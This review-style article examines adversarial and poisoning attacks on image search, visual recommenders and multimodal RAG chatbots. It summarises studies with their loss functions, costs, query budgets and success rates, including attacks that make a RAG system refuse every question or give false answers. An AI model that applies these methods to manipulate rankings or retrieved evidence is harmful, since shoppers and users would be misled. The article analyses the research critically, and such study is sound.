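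The trials probably leave the photo too far from the centroid. Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran 100,000 trials of a similar search on ImageBind, with a single label as the target. The altered images reached an average similarity of 0.37 to that label, compared with 0.96 for white-box attacks with the same budget. If a hub also reached a similarity of 0.37 to the centroid, its average similarity to the captions would be 0.454 × 0.37, or about 0.17. That would be enough to outrank most of the gallery, but it is well below the 0.311 that correct photos score.

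Zhang, Jha and colleagues also attacked a commercial model, Amazon's Titan, which customers can use but not inspect. When Titan was used as a classifier, images made on public surrogate models succeeded only 3% of the time. Square Attack alone succeeded for 30% of images, and for 42% when it started from the surrogate images. This combined attack took about 18,000 trials per image and cost about $1.08 at Amazon's prices. The researchers used only 50 images, so the gap between 30% and 42% is about six images.

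Even the images that succeeded on Titan might not have risen in search results. Images from the combined attack had an average similarity of 0.42 to their target labels, while real photos matching those labels averaged 0.47. The researchers stopped each attack once the target label came first, so more trials might have raised the similarity.

Whether a seller can run so many trials depends on who hosts the model. Some shops rent embeddings from a provider, and a seller could send his trials to that provider without using the shop's site. Zhang and colleagues give Google's Vertex AI as an example and cite Wayfair as a user. However, the visual search that Wayfair described in 2026 runs on its own fine-tuned model. If the shop keeps its model private, the seller usually gets no scores, and at JD SnapShop's limit of 500 searches a day, 100,000 trials would take 200 days.

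### Compressed indexes

Like a different model, the search method can keep the seller's image from ranking as calculated. Large systems rarely compare a query with every stored vector in full. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) describes a common shortcut called IVF-PQ. It first divides the vector space into cells, 4,096 in the paper's experiments, and assigns each image to the cell with the nearest centre. A search then looks only at images in the cells nearest to the query.

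Within a cell, the index stores a rounded version of each vector. It subtracts the cell's centre from the vector, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of 256 standard ones. A vector of 512 numbers then fits into eight bytes. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a later thesis on the same work, reports that this makes the index 256 times smaller and the search 500 times faster, but that the search misses more of the right images.

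Searches could miss a universal hub because it is filed under only one cell, and a search that doesn't open that cell never compares the hub with the query, however similar they are. A hub for one topic should be missed less often, because its target queries are close together and so more likely to open the same cells. Caption vectors might also fall into a few cells, since they share a direction, which would help the universal hub.

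Rounding is a problem mainly for an image that is only just ahead. CA+ stops promoting a candidate once it outranks its rivals, so a small rounding error can undo the promotion. The white-box hubs lead by a larger margin. These effects follow from how the index works. The experiments with CA+ and the MS COCO hubs don't measure them because they rank the whole gallery by exact distances or similarities.

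Fernandez and colleagues altered images to suit such an index, but for a harmless purpose. A photo agency may want edited copies of its pictures to lead back to the originals. An edit such as a crop or a change of colour can push the copy's vector across a cell boundary, and the search then misses the original. Before the agency publishes a photo, the method therefore changes its pixels to lower

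L = ‖x − q(x₀)‖² + λ‖I − I₀‖²

Here I₀ is the original photo and I is the altered one, x₀ and x are their vectors, and q(x₀) is the rounded vector already in the index. The first term pulls x towards q(x₀), the second keeps the visible change small, and λ sets the balance between them. Ten optimization steps are enough.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* tested this on an index of a million photos, deliberately compressed so heavily that searches often failed. When a search opened only one cell of the index, it could find at most about 13% of the edited copies of ordinary photos and about 32% of the edited copies of altered photos. The paper reports that opening one cell for altered photos worked about as well as opening 16 for ordinary ones.

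This change leaves the stored entry as it is and only helps people who search with a copy of that photo, so it isn't promotion. It does show that small pixel changes can move a vector away from a cell boundary and closer to a rounded value. The agency can target these changes precisely, since it has both the embedding model and the index. A seller doesn't have the cell centres or the standard pieces, which the operator computes from its own collection.

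## Does the method work in recommenders, where nobody types a query?

A recommender shows products before the shopper searches for anything, so the mug's seller has no query to target. Some recommenders, such as Mercari's panel of similar goods, work by image search, so the earlier results for photo queries apply to them. Others rank products for a particular person, and the attacker's success depends on what he knows about the users. An attacker with the platform's own data on every user could alter photos to put new products in the top five for up to 94% of users. An attacker who could only copy the features of a bestseller reached at most 6.5%. There is little evidence about attacks on encoders the attacker doesn't have.

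### How a recommender scores a new product

A visual recommender learns a vector for each user from past purchases or clicks and compares it with every product. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, give the formula for VBPR, a widely studied example. Its score for user u and product i is

score = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u·γ_i + θ_u·(E f_i)

The terms α and β_u are the same for every product a user might see, so they don't affect the ranking. The term β_i measures the product's overall popularity. The vectors γ_u and γ_i come from purchases, and their dot product is large when people with similar histories bought the product. Only the last term depends on the photo. An image encoder turns the photo into a list of features, f_i, and a learned matrix E shortens the list so it can be compared with θ_u, the user's visual taste.

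The taste vector θ_u takes the place of a query. The attacker can't see it because it exists only inside the platform, and a substitute is harder to collect than captions are.

The system can't learn β_i or γ_i for a new product because nobody has bought it yet, so the photo counts for more. The same is true of almost every listing on a second-hand site, where most items are unique. Liu and Larson add that a platform could stop sellers from changing a photo once sales begin, which would make the launch the main opportunity for an attack.

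Unlike cosine similarity, VBPR's dot product depends on the length of a vector as well as its direction. For example, a product with the vector (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.8 for two users with taste vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the seller can stretch the product's vector to (1.6, 0.8), both scores double, although the direction is the same.

### Three attackers with different knowledge

Liu and Larson tested 1,000 new products on each of two fashion collections. One was men's clothing from Amazon (34,244 users and 110,636 products), and the other came from the second-hand site Tradesy.com (33,864 users and 326,393 products). For each user, a first-stage recommender chose 1,000 products based on purchase histories. The researchers added one ordinary test product and one new product, and a visual recommender ranked all 1,002.

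Besides VBPR, they attacked two other visual recommenders. AlexRank has no taste vectors and ranks a product by the average distance between its image features and those of everything the user has bought. DVBPR drops VBPR's purchase terms and trains its own image encoder together with the taste vectors.

The insider attack assumes an attacker at the platform with access to the model and the user data. It alters the photo to raise the total predicted score over all users. For VBPR, this amounts to aiming the photo at the sum of the users' taste vectors, much as a hub is aimed at the centroid of captions. For DVBPR, the attack sums the exponentials of the scores, so a user with a score of 5 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 2. By contrast, CA+ focuses most on the queries where the candidate ranks worst.

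A newer objective, from the robust-ranking paper *Band Together* (2026), compares the product's score with that of the K-th product on each user's list. It passes the difference through an S-shaped function, so users count most when the product is close to the cut-off for their list.

The expert attack needs the image encoder but no user data. The attacker picks a "hook", a product that visibly sells well, and alters his photo until its features resemble the hook's:

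minimise over δ: ‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_hook)‖

Here X is his photo, δ is the change to its pixels, and Φ is the encoder. The hooks were Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy.

For the semantic attack, the seller needs only photo-editing software. He pastes a small picture of the hook beside his own product, perhaps with a line of text suggesting that the two go together. The table shows the share of users whose top five recommendations included the new product.

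| Collection and recommender | Unaltered photo | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.11% | 83.0% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.17% | 26.8% | 1.5% | 0.27% |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.10% | 72.1% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.03% | 94.0% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.22% | 7.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.11% | 27.1% | 3.8% | 0.05% |

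A product ranked at random among 1,002 would make the top five for 0.5% of users. The unaltered products did worse than that because the competing products already suited each user well. The expert attack clearly beat the 0.5% rate on DVBPR but never exceeded it on AlexRank.

This is probably because a bestseller is still one particular product. Copying the jeans' features brings a photo close to other jeans, but many users have never bought jeans. The medoid caption had the same weakness as a target for hubs. An insider, by contrast, can look for a point that is fairly close to everybody's purchases. The choice of hook also matters, and Liu and Larson note that the grey coat itself rarely made the top five.

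Even small percentages can be worth money. The semantic attack on DVBPR, which used no knowledge of the system, put the average Amazon product in front of about 620 users instead of 34. On Tradesy, the same attack made products appear less often.

The insider and expert attacks could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the 8/255 limit common elsewhere. On a sample of 100 Amazon products, the insider attack on AlexRank was almost as effective at the lower limit, reaching 81.8%. On DVBPR, lowering the limit to 8/255 cut the insider attack's rate from 70.4% to 3.9% and the expert attack's from 5.5% to 0.9%. Liu and Larson's conclusion that large changes are mostly unnecessary therefore doesn't hold for DVBPR, the recommender on which the expert attack did best.

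### Learning from the system's own rankings

An outsider can also learn a user's taste by watching how the recommendations change when a photo is altered. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows the public image encoder and what the target user has bought, but nothing about the recommender built on top of the encoder. The attacker opens an account, gives it the same purchase history and sees the same recommendations as that user.

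The attack relies on the chain rule, with s for the score, f for the image features and p for the pixels:

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

The attacker can compute the last factor, because he has the encoder. To estimate ∂s/∂f, he uploads a few dozen slightly different versions of the photo. He computes the features of each version himself and reads off the score the system gives it. If ΔF holds the changes in features and Δs the changes in score, he solves

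ΔF · x = Δs

for x, the estimated slope. If the site shows only rankings, he uses 1 − r/N as the score, where r is the product's place and N the size of the catalogue. He then moves every pixel value by at most 1/255 in the direction that should raise the score, and repeats.

The encoder produces 2,048 features, so 32 versions leave many possible solutions, and the method takes the smallest. With 2,048 versions there is a single exact solution, but it overfits that particular set, and the attack failed.

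Cohen and colleagues ran this attack on VBPR and DeepStyle, a related recommender that also uses product categories. They used two Amazon collections. One covered clothing, shoes and jewellery, with 127,055 users and 455,412 products, and the other covered electronics, with 176,607 users and 224,852 products. Each test paired a random user with a random product, and the table shows how often the product reached that user's top 20.

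| What the attacker sees | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Scores | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| Full ranking | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw only rankings as when he saw scores. In the last row, the product often starts too far down to be visible, so the attacker brings it into view by adding a purchase to his account. Oddly, this attacker did better on electronics with VBPR than one who saw the full ranking. Each test had only 100 pairs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

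These attacks took 20 steps with 32 versions each, or 640 uploads. About 240 uploads were enough for a success rate of roughly 50% on clothing. This is far fewer trials than Square Attack used because this attacker has the encoder. But if the shop takes an hour to process each upload, all 640 would take almost four weeks.

To promote a product to all users, Cohen and colleagues created 200 accounts with one random purchase each and tried to raise the product's ranking for all of them. A change to the image that raised the product's score for one account lowered it for many others, as expected when tastes differ. They got better results by ordering the accounts by how highly each already ranked the product and always working on the one a quarter of the way down the list. With only the top 1% of the ranking visible, this brought a product into the top 20 for about 1.6% of users, or some 2,000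 people in the clothing collection.

### Generated photos in place of pixel noise

A change of 32/255 can leave visible grain. In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use an image generator to hide the change. They sort the shop's photos by features into clusters and use the most popular product in the seller's own cluster as the hook. Because the hook already looks similar to the seller's product, a smaller change is enough. They mix this change into the random noise from which a diffusion model builds images, and steer the model back towards the original photo. The model removes noise that looks unnatural but should keep the part of the change that shifts the features.

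The photos looked much better than those from Liu and Larson's attack, but the promotion was slight. In the best case, on VBPR with Amazon beauty products, the share of users with the product in their top five rose from 0.95% to 1.49%, about 47 more people out of 8,787. Top-20 rates rose by 0.04 to 0.35 percentage points across three recommenders and two collections.

Purchase history may explain why. Chen and colleagues promoted unpopular products, but each had at least ten purchases or other interactions, so VBPR had already learned something about them that a photo couldn't change. The starting figures are also hard to interpret, because the unpopular beauty products were in the top 20 for 6.7% of VBPR's users before any attack, while the average product in a catalogue of 1,480 would be there for only about 1.4%.

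Yang and colleagues (2024) transferred the visual style of popular products to the seller's photo. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran that attack under the name SPAF and compared it with their own. AUV-Fusion assumes the attacker knows the purchase histories of 10% of users. It uses these histories to learn vectors that represent users' tastes. A small network turns the vectors into a change to the compressed image inside a diffusion model, which then redraws the photo.

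On the Amazon men's clothing data, AUV-Fusion brought products into VBPR's top five for 2.0% of users, while SPAF did so for 0.24%. Without the change based on users' tastes, AUV-Fusion still reached 0.82%, so redrawing the photo may account for a good part of the effect. Ling and colleagues compare the attacks only with one another and give no rate for the unaltered photos.

### Encoders the attacker doesn't have

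Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the same ResNet-152 encoder that the recommenders used, so their results don't show whether the attack works against a different encoder. Cohen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the encoder.

Liu and Larson came closer to a transfer test with an older kind of attack. They altered photos so that the public network AlexNet would classify them as the most popular type of product, then tested them on DVBPR, which has a different encoder. The top-5 rate fell slightly in three of four tests and rose by 0.7 percentage points in the fourth. Because the attack targeted a category instead of a hook, these results can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the weaker target.

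AUV-Fusion uses a ready-made network, such as a ResNet, instead of the victim's encoder. The paper also gives ResNet as its example of a recommender's encoder, so the 2.0% on VBPR may come from attacking a familiar encoder. DVBPR is a better test because it trains its own encoder. On DVBPR, products altered by AUV-Fusion reached the top five for 0.11% of Amazon users and 0.20% of Tradesy users. Liu and Larson's unaltered products had reached 0.10% and 0.11% on the same collections. The two studies promoted different products, but the comparison gives little evidence that the attack transferred.

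Ling and colleagues also report a "cross-system" test, in which AUV-Fusion learned from Tradesy and still reached 1.9% on Amazon. The shop and its customers were different, but the recommender was VBPR in both cases. The attacker may therefore not need purchase data from the shop he attacks.

Visible edits look more promising for a seller who doesn't know the model. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied new short videos, which a platform must rank before anyone has watched them. An attacker with full access to the model altered a video's pixels so that it entered the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users. The rate fell to 0.6% after simulated platform processing, which compressed, resized and sometimes cropped the upload.

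The researchers then let the attacker add captions and stickers to the cover image, recolour it and put hashtags in the title. After 200 trials, the best edits raised a video by 32 percentage points in the ranking, even with the processing, and took it into the top 500 for 15.2% of the target users, up from 1.5%. Edits chosen on a surrogate model, without access to the real one, still gained 24 points. Random words gained almost 26, so busy covers and titles seem to raise a video's rank whatever the words mean. Part of this gain comes from titles, which a planted image alone can't change.

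### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders pass product texts and image features to a language model, which generates the recommendations. If an altered photo makes a mug look like jeans to the encoder, the text still describes a mug. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore change the photo and the text together in *VENOMREC*.

The attack poisons the recommender's training data. The attacker controls 0.1% of users, about 39 accounts in the Amazon clothing collection, and gives them histories that combine his product with bestsellers. He also alters the product's image and text to bring them closer to the centroid of bestsellers in its category. In each round, he finds the parts of the image and the words that most affect how the model combines the two, changes them, and checks that the image and text still match.

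The attack targeted VIP5, which combines CLIP image features with the language model T5. The products came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and never appeared in the top 20 before the attack. Afterwards, they appeared there for 71.7% of clothing users, 58.4% of sports users and 86.7% of toy users. Liu and Larson's expert attack reached 12.5% on clothing and 32.0% on toys.

Much of this success does not depend on images. On clothing, the planted purchase histories alone reached a rate of 26.7%. Changing the image as well raised it to 41.7%, adding separate changes to the text raised it to 56.2%, and coordinating the image and text changes raised it to 71.7%. The attacker also knew that the system used CLIP, and the method changes extracted image features, which is easier than finding pixels that produce them.

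### The stage before the image counts

Large platforms often narrow the catalogue with a first stage that takes little compute, then use a visual recommender to rank what is left. Liu and Larson put their new product on every user's shortlist themselves, on the grounds that platforms add some new items to help them get their first sales. This is reasonable, but it means the attacker doesn't have to get the product through the first stage. A first stage that uses only purchase history has no basis for choosing a mug that nobody has bought, and changing the mug's photo would not help.

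Cohen and colleagues ranked the whole catalogue instead of a shortlist, so each product had hundreds of thousands of rivals. As a simple comparison, they replaced a product's photo with that of the most popular product in its category. The product rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20, even though its image features now matched the bestseller's exactly. The expert attack's 6.5% therefore probably owes a lot to the shortlist of 1,002.

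An altered photo can raise a product's rank even when a recommender relies mostly on purchases. Adding images to a purchase-based recommender improved its ranking accuracy by 23% for clothing but only 2% for electronics. Yet an attacker with full access to VBPR, a recommender that combines images with purchase data, got randomly chosen electronics into one targeted user's top 20 in 60% of tests. The 2% gain measures how much unaltered photos help predict purchases, and an attacker can push the image's contribution to a product's score far beyond what those photos produce.

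## Does a planted image still get through when a language model reads the results?

A shop can put a chatbot in front of its image search, so that shoppers' questions get a written answer instead of a page of pictures. The mug's seller then has to get his photo among the few images the chatbot reads. In tests so far, an unrelated image altered on one embedding model almost never reached the chatbot when the system used a different embedding model. Images that already showed the subject of the question got through much more often, and some of them could be made without access to any model in the system.

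### Being retrieved and being believed

Such a chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system embeds the question, fetches the closest items from a gallery and passes them to a language model along with the question. If the items are images, the model is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and writes text. Retrieval lets the model answer from a current catalogue or manual instead of from what it learned in training.

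An attack on a RAG system succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted image and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. If the system retrieves the image for 60% of questions and the model gives the attacker's answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 30% of questions.

A planted image must rank higher to reach a language model than to reach a person using an ordinary search. An image ranked 12th still appears on a page of fifty results, but a chatbot that reads only the top image or the top five never receives it. However, an image ranked first may be the only evidence the model has.

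### One loss for both conditions

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked systems that answer questions from PDF documents. These systems store a screenshot of every page, which keeps the charts and tables that text extraction tends to lose. The attacker takes an arbitrary page, alters its pixels and adds it to the gallery. The attack runs 250 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a joint loss:

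L = 2 × L_R + L_G

L_R is the retrieval loss. With S for the similarity between a query q and the altered page I, it is

L_R = Σ S(q, I) over the other queries − Σ S(q, I) over the target queries

Lowering the retrieval loss moves the page closer to the target queries and away from the rest, so that it stays out of searches where somebody might notice it. The generation loss, L_G, measures how unlikely the vision-language model is to give the desired answers after reading the page. The desired answer is the attacker's for a target query and the correct one for any other query.

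In a universal attack, every query is a target, so the retrieval loss has no sum over non-target queries and is almost the same as the loss for an adversarial hub. But the pixels also have to control the answer, which can make the image harder to optimize for retrieval.

### Two collections and three embedding models

Both collections come from ViDoRe, a benchmark for document search. One has 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence, with one right page per question. The other has 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' reports on environmental and social matters, and 52 questions with an average of 2.5 relevant pages each. For the universal attack, Shereen and colleagues used 80% of the questions to make the image and tested it on the other 20%.

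CLIP ViT-Large suits the task least of the three embedding models. OpenAI did not train it for document search, and it put the right page first for only 21% of the test questions on artificial intelligence. GME, which its developers fine-tuned from a vision-language model, did so for 58%, and ColPali for 67%.

ColPali also scores pages differently. It makes one vector for each small piece of the question and one for each small piece of the page, and compares them with a rule called MaxSim:

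score = Σ max (qᵢ · pⱼ), taking the best page vector pⱼ for each query vector qᵢ

A page scores well if it has a good match somewhere for every part of the question. A page about rooftop solar panels could match "solar" in a heading and "roof" in a photo.

### A page made for one question

In the basic targeted test, the attacker knows the exact question. The researchers made five images for each pair of models, starting each image from a different page. The table gives top-1 and top-5 rates for the collection on artificial intelligence, averaged over three vision-language models. These rates are rough because the researchers aimed every image at the same question.

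| How the attacker made the image | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the victim's own models | 100% / 100% | 53% / 93% | 73% / 100% |
| On a set of models that includes the victim's | 100% / 100% | 40% / 60% | 0% / 20% |
| On a set that leaves out the victim's | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| On one different pair of models | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| By asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for a picture | 100% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
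| By asking GPT-5 for a picture | 40% / 40% | 20% / 40% | 40% / 40% |

On the restaurant reports, white-box images ranked first for their target question on all three models. ColPali's and GME's partial resistance on the other collection may therefore be due more to that one question than to the models.

Adding target questions made the attack harder. When one image targeted a question and its four nearest neighbours, it came first 83% of the time on CLIP, 15% on ColPali and 21% on GME, though it reached the top five at least 60% of the time on all three. On ColPali and GME, an image targeting two unrelated questions came first more often than one targeting five related questions, at 57% and 47% respectively.

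Rewording the questions with a language model did little to protect CLIP or GME. CLIP still retrieved the planted image first every time, and GME did so 80% of the time. On ColPali, the rate fell to 20%. This agrees with the earlier finding for Collisio that exact wording matters little on CLIP but more on some newer models.

### A page made for every question

The universal attack tries to make the system useless by having it answer every question with "I will not reply to you!" The rates below are again for the top one and the top five.

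| Collection and attacker | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, victim's own models | 95% / 100% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 16% |
| Restaurant reports, victim's own models | 72% / 97% | 5% / 6% | 0% / 11% |
| Artificial intelligence, set that includes the victim's models | 7% / 33% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 4% |
| Artificial intelligence, set that leaves them out | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

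CLIP retrieved a single altered page for nearly every unseen question, much as it had retrieved the hubs for captions, while ColPali and GME largely resisted even an attacker with full access. The generation condition was easier to meet. When the researchers gave the universal image directly to the vision-language model, most combinations of models produced the refusal almost word for word, including those in which the embedding model would never have retrieved the image.

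Shereen and colleagues attribute the resistance of ColPali and GME to a smaller modality gap. In their two-dimensional map of the vectors, CLIP's questions and pages formed separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME were mixed together. Photo queries also share a cluster with the gallery, which is why they resisted hubs. ColPali and GME are also much better at this kind of search, so the right page is harder to outrank.

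MaxSim accounts for part of ColPali's resistance. When the researchers replaced the maximum in the formula with an average, the universal image's top-1 rate rose from 0% to 25%. A softer version of the maximum gave 5% or 15%, depending on whether the model received a text prompt with the image. But ColPali's developers trained it to use MaxSim, so these variants may also be worse at finding the right page.

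### Retrieval on an unknown embedding model

Retrieval fell to zero when the attacker worked without the victim's embedding model, in both the targeted and the universal attack, whether counting only the top result or the top five. This is easy to misread because the paper also includes tests where the attacker had one of the two models.

When the attacker had the right vision-language model but the wrong embedding model, the model's answer with the targeted image scored 0.85 for similarity to the one the attacker wanted. The researchers put the image straight into the model's input for this measure, so the score doesn't show whether the system would have retrieved it. When the attacker had the right embedding model but the wrong vision-language model, the image came first 76% of the time and reached the top five 98% of the time, but the answer was no closer to the attacker's than in a complete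 transfer.

For the universal attack, the corresponding retrieval rates with the right embedding model average 32% and 40% across three models. Neither average describes any one model, because CLIP's rates are close to 100% and the other two models' rates are close to zero.

Using several surrogate models helped only if the victim model was among them. Even then, an image made for all of them did worse on GME than one made for GME alone.

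These zeros have a limited scope because the study used only three embedding models. A set that excluded the victim contained at most two, and neither was closely related to it. The zeros therefore don't cover a shop that runs a fine-tuned CLIP when the attacker used the original CLIP.

The pictures made by Gemini show that an attacker doesn't need gradients. Gemini received the question, the attacker's desired answer and the names of the models, and drew a picture to match. Shereen and colleagues attribute the success to words written in the pictures, which the embedding models can read. On GME, these pictures ranked first more often than pages altered with full access to the model. The method failed for broader targets, with a top-1 rate of 1% for five related questions and 0% for all questions.

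### Pictures made on CLIP that reached OpenCLIP

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, report that images made using CLIP remained highly effective when the system used OpenCLIP or SigLIP instead. This seems to contradict the zeros above.

The attack starts with a picture that fits the question. In one example, the question is how many characters are in the painting *Twelfth Night*, and the right answer is three. The attacker has GPT-4 choose a wrong answer, five, and write a caption for a version of the painting with five figures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then generates a picture from that caption. A stronger version of the attack alters the picture's pixels to raise its CLIP similarity to the question.

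The table shows how often the planted picture came first for 125 questions from MultimodalQA, a collection of questions that need pictures, tables or text to answer. The researchers repeated the attack with captions from Mistral 7B, a weaker language model.

| Planted picture | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 caption, unaltered | 36.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 caption, altered on CLIP | 88.8% | 52.8% |
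| Mistral caption, unaltered | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Mistral caption, altered on CLIP | 100.0% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4's captions, OpenCLIP already retrieved 44.8% of the pictures before any pixels were changed, and the changes made on CLIP added only 8 points, or ten questions. Most of the apparent transfer therefore didn't come from the pixel changes. With Mistral's captions, the changes added almost 45 points, which is too many to be chance. Oddly, Mistral's pictures started out weaker but ended up higher. The same happened on CLIP, so the two runs may have differed in something besides the captions. The pixel changes do carry over to OpenCLIP, but these results leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

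The gallery also made success easier. Ha and colleagues built it from the questions' own images, one per question, so it probably held only a few hundred. Few of them would be similar to a picture of a painting called *Twelfth Night*.

Ha and colleagues also tried a universal attack, which started from random noise with no relevant content. With five such images, CLIP retrieved the right picture for 1.6% of questions, down from 83.2%. The researchers tested the images on the same questions they had aimed them at, so the result doesn't cover unseen questions. On OpenCLIP, the images' vectors shifted away from the questions, and they describe the transfer as weaker.

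### Does the caption explain the difference?

The attackers in Ha and colleagues' study wrote a caption for every picture, while those who altered document pages had no text to add. Shereen and colleagues argue that adding text makes an attack much simpler.

The caption can't have helped the image get retrieved, because the system compares the question only with the images. Ha and colleagues confirmed this by pairing the misleading captions with blank or irrelevant images, none of which the system retrieved.

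In some tests, the system fetched five pictures and had a vision-language model choose the most relevant. On OpenCLIP, the vision-language model kept the altered picture for 52.8% of questions when it saw only the image and for 68.8% when it also saw the caption.

Other systems also use text in the search itself. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked a system in which each query and each stored record combine an image with text. For example, a user might upload a photo of a building and ask when it opened. The attacker knows both parts of the query and creates both parts of the planted record. With five planted records per query in a database of 481,782, the attack produced the chosen answer up to 98% of the time. One version needs no access to the embedding model, but it is a poor test of whether altered pixels transfer because the attacker also controls the text.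 Liu and colleagues note that poisoning only the image or only the text makes a record harder to retrieve.

### Does a shared model family explain it?

CLIP and OpenCLIP are closely related, while CLIP, GME and ColPali are not. This fits the pattern, as do the hubs, which transferred easily between ImageBind and OpenCLIP because the two share an image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes the same opportunity for attacks on a model's answers, since an image made on an open model can work against any system with the same architecture or vision encoder.

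The relevance of the starting picture explains more of the attack's success than model family alone. Much of the success on OpenCLIP came from unaltered pictures, and the attack also worked on SigLIP, which was trained with a different method. An attack that turns an unrelated page into a match depends entirely on pixel changes, so it fails when they stop working. The altered painting can still match the query in that case because the painting remains visible.

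No study has separated the two explanations by altering both unrelated and relevant pictures using the same surrogate model, then testing them on models closely and distantly related to it. The closest to such a test is a November 2026 attack that uses unrelated pictures and several CLIP-like models.

### Altering only the image

In *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can submit images but no text. The system writes the captions, so the attacker cannot submit false ones. As in Liu and colleagues' study, each query is a photo with a question, and the database holds the same 481,782 records. The system adds each query's image and text vectors to get a single vector, and does the same for each record.

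The attacker starts from a photo that has nothing to do with the query. He doesn't choose a wrong answer, but tries to crowd out the useful records so that the model fails to find the right one. The retrieval loss is

L_r = max(0, b + 0.3 − s)

where s is the similarity between the altered image and the query, and b is the score of the best record already in the database. The margin of 0.3 compensates for the caption, which the system will add later and which describes an unrelated scene. Unlike CA+, which stops as soon as a candidate is ahead, this loss asks for a clear lead. Two further terms keep the automatic caption accurate and the photo natural.

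When the attacker had full access to the embedding model, one planted image ranked first for 98.1% of queries on UniIR, a CLIP-based model, 71.9% on SigLIP and 81.1% on an ordinary CLIP. When Ju and colleagues added the original photos or random noise instead, none reached the top three, so the pixel changes caused the high rankings.

The changes rarely worked on a different embedding model, where a planted image reached the top three for only 3% of queries. This strongly supports the zero transfer rates in document search, since the models here are more alike and the measure is more generous. However, the captions made transfer harder, because half of each record's score came from text about the wrong subject. Transfer might have been somewhat better with image vectors alone.

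In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also consider gradient-based attacks on document search weak when they are built on one model and used against another whose internals the attacker can't see. They cite Alejandro Paredes La Torre's 2026 study of attacks on vision-language models as support.

### New questions on the same model

Ju and colleagues' images worked much better with new questions than with new models. When the questions were reworded, 84.4% of the successful attacks still worked. This is an easy test, because the photo in the query stayed the same and supplies half of the query's vector.

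They also made images for 25 categories of queries, aiming each image at the centre of its category. With one image per category, a planted image came first for 85.7% of queries on UniIR, 48.1% on SigLIP and 35.2% on CLIP. These figures are probably somewhat too high for unseen queries, because the researchers computed each centre from queries that included the ones they tested.

More surprisingly, the images also ranked highly in WebQA, a different collection where the queries contain no photo. When the system ranked records by image alone, at least one planted image was in the top three for 85.3% to 98.5% of questions. The modality gap may explain this. The attack had aimed each image at a combination of photo and text, which pulled its vector towards the text cluster and so closer to any text query. These figures don't show how often a single image would appear, because the attack had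 produced three images for each of 1,000 queries and a hit by any of them counted.

Captions largely removed this advantage. The rate fell to between 40.9% and 80.9% when captions made up a quarter of each record's vector, and to between 17.9% and 27.3% when they made up half.

### When retrieval is not enough

In one test by Ju and colleagues using SigLIP, a single planted image reached the top three for every query but spoiled only 22.8% of the answers, because the model could still use the other two records. Three planted images spoiled 95.2%.

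Across all models, the attack spoiled 77.6% of answers. The researchers counted only queries that the vision-language model got wrong on its own but right with clean records, because the attack could undo the benefit of the search only on those queries. At most 262 of the 1,000 queries qualified, and for one pair of models 35 did.

The same study tested older attacks that rely on false text, but without letting the attacker control the captions, and these attacks spoiled only 2.3% of answers. Some planted a copy of the user's own photo, which the system readily retrieved, but the photo's accurate caption supported the right answer. Others tuned an image's pixels to work with a false caption, and the image dropped out of the results once the system replaced that caption.

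### Putting the false answer into the picture

Liang and colleagues avoid the transfer problem by not using an embedding model. Their attacker takes a real picture that answers the question and edits the detail that gives the answer. For "How many toes does a rooster have?", the attacker could change only the number of toes. One model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and another model checks that the result supports the wrong answer. A single round of this succeeded for 4,416 of 6,046 questions.

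The researchers added 1,260 of these pictures, one at a time, to galleries of everyday photos. The table shows how often the edited picture ranked first among 30,000.

| Embedding model | MS COCO gallery | Flickr30k gallery |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The most modern of the three models was the easiest to fool, the reverse of what happened with altered document pages. An edited picture of a rooster still shows a rooster, and a better model is better at recognising that such a picture suits a question about roosters.

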